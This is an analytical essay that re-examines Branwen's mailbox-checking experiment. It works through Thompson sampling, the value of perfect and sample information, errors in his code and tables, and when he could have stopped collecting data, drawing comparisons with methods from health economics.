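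Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when it was meant for dividing patients between treatments in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with three options that have estimated success rates of 60%, 40% and 40%. The first two estimates are based on plenty of data and the third on very little. Someone who always takes the option with the best estimate will probably never try the third, even though it might be the best. Thompson sampling picks the third option 18% of the time, which is the probability that it is the best, and almost never picks the second.

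Branwen found no published code for problems with more than three or four options, so he wrote his own for the mailbox problem, where the options are times of day. The steps of Thompson sampling are the same for any number of options, and *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) analyses them for infinitely many.

The first step is easy to get wrong. The main text of *When Should I Check The Mail?* describes drawing "a check time from the current posterior", which a reader could take to mean drawing a possible delivery time and walking out then. The code in Branwen's appendix correctly draws a mean and a spread. In the hand-worked example, walking out at a randomly drawn delivery time has an expected loss of about 157, worse than always going at 11:00, and more data would not improve it much. Russo and colleagues warn against a similar mistake,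 drawing a plausible observation instead of a plausible success rate.

Branwen tested the program on a simulated carrier for 500 checks, starting with one recorded check and his usual priors. At first it chose times too late in the day. By about the hundredth check it usually chose times close to the best one, though it still occasionally tried others.

This was a single run, and Branwen did not compare it with the simpler rule of always walking at the time currently estimated to be best. That rule might do nearly as well here, because each check also provides information about other times. In Russo and colleagues' example, by contrast, trying one option reveals nothing about the others.

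Branwen never used Thompson sampling on his own mailbox because he did not want to reorganise his mornings around it. He expected about 30 packages a year, so a hundred checks made only when a package was due would have taken more than three years. He assumed any estimate of the delivery time would be worthless by then.

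## What more information would be worth

Those two assumptions, 30 packages a year and a three-year limit, also determine the total value of a better walking time. Branwen discounted later savings at 5% a year, so a saving of 1 pseudo-minute per package comes to 81.7 over the three years:

```
30 × (1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³)  =  81.7
```

His usual shortcut treats a saving as lasting forever and would have multiplied it by about 615.

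Checking the mail ten minutes later than the best time loses 1.7 pseudo-minutes per package, or about 137 in total. *When Should I Check The Mail?* gives 163, because Branwen rounded the 1.7 up to 2 before multiplying.

### An impossible figure for perfect information

Branwen calculated an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of 5,087 pseudo-minutes, which is more than any information could save him. Even if he knew when each package would arrive, he would still have to walk out once to collect it, for a loss of 60. Checking at the best time had an expected loss of 108.5, so perfect information could save at most 48.5 per package, or about 3,960 over three years.

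As published, the program draws a delivery time from the predictions and looks up the expected loss from walking out at that time, with the actual delivery time still unknown. It then subtracts the loss at the best time and averages over many draws. The result, 62.3 per package, is the extra loss for someone who goes out each day at a plausible delivery time picked at random. Nobody would use information that way, and the program should instead have compared, for each drawn delivery time, the loss from going at 11:40 with the loss of 60 from going just as the mail arrives.

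With the current carrier's estimates alone, the limit falls to about 3,400.

### Knowing the day and knowing the carrier

The prose in *When Should I Check The Mail?* describes a different kind of perfect information. Branwen imagines estimating the best time as minute 688 when it is really 698, and asks what he would pay to learn the truth. This information about the carrier's habits would let him choose the best fixed time, but he still wouldn't know when the mail was coming on a given day.

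Health economists face the same distinction. A trial can improve the estimate of how well a treatment works on average, while a new biomarker might show which patients it will help. Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research*, note that existing methods value these two kinds of research separately, and put both on one scale. In their illustrative example, explaining the differences between patients was worth more than improving the estimates of the averages. In health economics, "EVPI" normally covers only uncertainty about the averages, so two people can calculate very different EVPIs for the same problem.

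For the mailbox, knowing the carrier's habits exactly is worth far less than knowing the delivery time each day. The loss curve is roughly a parabola near its minimum. Since a ten-minute error adds 1.68, an error of m minutes adds about 0.0168 × m². If the best time is uncertain by 5 minutes (one standard deviation), knowing the habits exactly would save 0.42 per package, or about 34 in total. If it is uncertain by 10 minutes, the total is about 137. These totals are equivalent to about half a walk and a little over two walks.

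The parabola is an approximation that treats early and late errors alike, although going early is worse, and leaves out how the curve changes with the spread of delivery times. In a separate rough calculation from the current carrier's estimates, the uncertainty in the best time is about 4 minutes and the value of removing it is about 45. Branwen could have gained around 500 without new information by going back sooner after finding the box empty.

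Further checks can't be worth more than knowing the habits exactly, because the checks only help to estimate those habits. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows the same limit in a planned medical trial. The trial's EVSI rises from about £97 with 20 patients in each arm to £320 with 2,000, but it can't exceed £329, the value of knowing the treatment's effect exactly.

Knowing the habits would have been worth much more before Branwen had any data. With his original prior, a rough calculation gives an expected loss of 128.6 per package if he checked at the best time, compared with an average of about 116.3 if he knew the habits. The difference is about 1,000 pseudo-minutes over three years, or between 16 and 17 walks. By the end of September, his records had removed most of his uncertainty about the habits.

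### An alert or a logger

The sensors Branwen considered differ in which of these two kinds of information they provide. The prices are those he found in 2015 and 2016.

| Device | Price | What it provides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag that pops up when the mailbox opens | $16 | Today's delivery, if he looks out for it | Everyone who uses the box must reset it |
| Long-range wireless alert | $50 | Today's delivery | No stated battery life |
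| Arduino logger, battery and switch | $41 to $48 | A record to read later | He would have to learn electronics |
| Solar-powered Raspberry Pi | $100 or more | A record to read later | Complicated to build and power |

Branwen objected that with the flag or the alert he would still have to write the times down. He would need those times to estimate the carrier's habits, but an alert when the mail arrives leaves little need for an estimate. He recognised that a wireless sensor might "obviate the problem entirely", yet the device he considered most seriously was the logger, which would mainly have helped him learn the carrier's habits.

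An alert worth 3,960 pseudo-minutes saves the equivalent of 66 walks, so at $50 it is a good purchase if avoiding one walk is worth more than about 76 cents to Branwen. Given the data he already has, the logger saves the equivalent of at most about two walks, so it costs about $18 per walk avoided.

The figure for the alert assumes that it works at that distance for three years and that he can leave the house whenever it sounds. It also depends on how much he minds waiting. In the hand-worked example, an alert saves about 47 pseudo-minutes per package, and about 42 of those are waiting time. The alert saves few walks because he already finds the mail on his first walk more than nine times in ten. If he didn't mind the wait, he could go at 13:00 every day and wouldn't need an alert.

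### What one more check is worth

To calculate the EVSI of another check, Branwen would first choose a time for it, such as 11:25, and then:

1. Draw a possible mean and spread for the carrier from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a delivery from them and record whether a check at 11:25 would have found mail.
3. Add that result to the real data and refit the model.
4. Find the new best walking time and its expected loss.
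5. Repeat many times, average these minimum losses, and subtract the average from the current minimum loss.

Multiplying the answer by 81.7 gives the three-year value, which he can then compare with the 60 for a special walk.

A single check is even easier because it has only two possible results. He can fit the model once with "mail there" added and once with "box empty" added, then weight each minimum loss by the probability of that result, as with the neighbour's two answers. Simulation becomes useful for a batch of checks, since ten checks have 1,024 possible sequences of results.

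By the end of September, one more check was worth less than 1 pseudo-minute even at the most useful time, about 11:25, according to a rough calculation from the current carrier's estimates. Branwen would learn nearly as much about when to go from a walk at 11:34 to collect a package, so he had no reason to make a special trip.

The general method can take a lot of computing. Vervaart, Strong and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, applied it to a medical version of Branwen's problem, deciding whether to keep collecting data in an ongoing trial where many of the event times are censored. They simulated 6,000 possible future datasets and drew 2,000 posterior values for each. This took almost seven hours with one statistical model and about 80 hours with four.

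They then replaced the refitting with a regression. For each simulated dataset, they recorded a short summary of the data and the benefit of each treatment under the parameters that had produced the data. The regression, which predicts the benefit from the summary, gave nearly the same answers in less than 40 seconds. Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data*, extended the regression method to studies with missing data and found that missing data lower the EVSI.

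### The value of data already seen

Branwen's loop calculates something else. For each number of observations n, it takes the *first n records he had actually collected*, fits the model, and compares the expected loss at the new best time with the expected loss at the original one. In symbols, if a₀ is the original time and x is the data, the loop computes:

```
saving given x  =  E[L(a₀, t) | x]  −  min_a E[L(a, t) | x]
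```

This is a legitimate quantity, which course slides from Linköping University call the value of sample information given a result. The EVSI is its average over all possible results. In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) use this form of the EVSI alongside the one that subtracts average minimum losses. The two forms have the same true value but different random errors in a simulation, and they show how to combine them into a more accurate estimate than either gives alone.

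Branwen's loop leaves out the average over possible results. It repeats each calculation ten times, but for sample sizes up to the real one, every repetition uses the same records, so only the random error in JAGS varies. For larger samples, it resamples his existing records instead of simulating new ones from the posterior.

That random error produces a false gain in the results table. Because of a quirk in R, the row for zero observations already includes the first check, so it uses the same data as the row for one observation. Yet the table shows a gain of 12 pseudo-minutes from the first row to the second. The program picks the lowest point on a slightly noisy loss curve, and that point tends to look a little better than it is. The false gain is more than ten times the real value of another check at the end of September.

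Branwen had made a similar mistake in his 2012 post on self-experiments, where he gave $205, the amount he would save by giving up melatonin, as the value of perfect information. Vaniver pointed out in a comment that this was the value of one particular result, a perfect negative one. Since that result had only a 20% chance, the value of perfect information was $41.

Vaniver also questioned whether the experiment could have changed Branwen's mind. If the experiment was right 95% of the time, a negative result would still leave a 17% chance that melatonin worked. Melatonin was so cheap and its benefits so large that it might be worth taking even at those odds, in which case a single negative result would have no value. Branwen replied that he hadn't noticed he was assuming he would stop taking melatonin immediately.

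### When Branwen could have stopped

From his table, Branwen concluded that he should have collected 13 observations and then stopped. The table does not support that number. It charges 60 for each observation and subtracts the total from the saving:

| Observations | Saving | Charge for walks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 299 | 300 | −1 |
| 7 | 633 | 420 | +213 |
| 11 | 758 | 660 | +98 |
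| 12 | 695 | 720 | −25 |
| 13 | 496 | 780 | −284 |

The best net result is at 7 observations, and by 13 the losses from the walks far exceed the savings. Branwen gives 11:27 as the best time to walk to the mailbox after 13 observations, but that figure comes from the table's thirteenth row, which is for 12 observations. The best time after 13 is about 11:31.

The savings are also too large, because the program measures them from the wrong starting point. Branwen found the box empty on his first check, at 11:00, and that result moved the best time to about 11:52. He blamed his priors for the late start, but by a rough calculation the best time under the priors alone was about 11:37. Measured from 11:37, the saving after seven checks falls from 633 to roughly 100, much less than the 420 charged for the walks.

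The first few checks may still have been worth making. Before he made them, for all he knew, the carrier came at 10:15 or at noon, and a few checks would have revealed that. Their expected value was higher than what they actually saved, which was little because they happened to confirm a good guess.

Branwen also wrote that at around 48 observations the best time "actually stops changing entirely". The table appears to combine two runs of the program, the first of which had only 47 real checks. Up to n = 47, the best time follows the results of his walks in order, nearly always moving later after an empty box and earlier after a successful check. From 48 to 57 it hardly moves, as expected if the program was averaging over redrawn copies of those 47 checks. At 58 it jumps by ten minutes, apparently because the remaining rows come from a later run on all 85 records.

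The published code begins with the exact delivery times, including the earlier carrier's, so rerunning it would not reproduce the early rows or show how many yes-or-no checks were enough.

The charge of 60 per observation is another problem. If Branwen was going out for the mail anyway, writing down the result took almost no extra effort, and an exact time from a tracking email required no walk. At 30 packages a year, he would have expected eight or nine during the 102 days of his records, so most of the walks were not for packages. *When Should I Check The Mail?* doesn't say how many walks he would have made without the experiment.

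A proper stopping rule compares the expected gain from further data with the *extra* cost of collecting it. Vervaart and colleagues did this for their simulated trials. Extending the trial by about four years was worthwhile if patients could receive the new treatment in the meantime, but the best extension was about two years or less if they had to wait for the results. Branwen's position was easier because he could use his best estimate every day while he kept recording.

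Perfect knowledge of the mailman's habits was worth 1,000 pseudo-minutes at the start, which limits the number of walks worth making only to learn to 16. The best number must be lower, since a few yes-or-no checks reveal less than that. Branwen's 13 is within the limit, but his calculation doesn't justify it.

His broader conclusion, that he could have stopped much sooner, is right because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. From the fifth check to the forty-seventh, the best time in his table stays between about 11:25 and 11:37. In the hand-worked example, every time in that range has an expected loss within about 3 pseudo-minutes of the minimum. Another two months of data could therefore barely improve the walking time he had after less than a week of checks.
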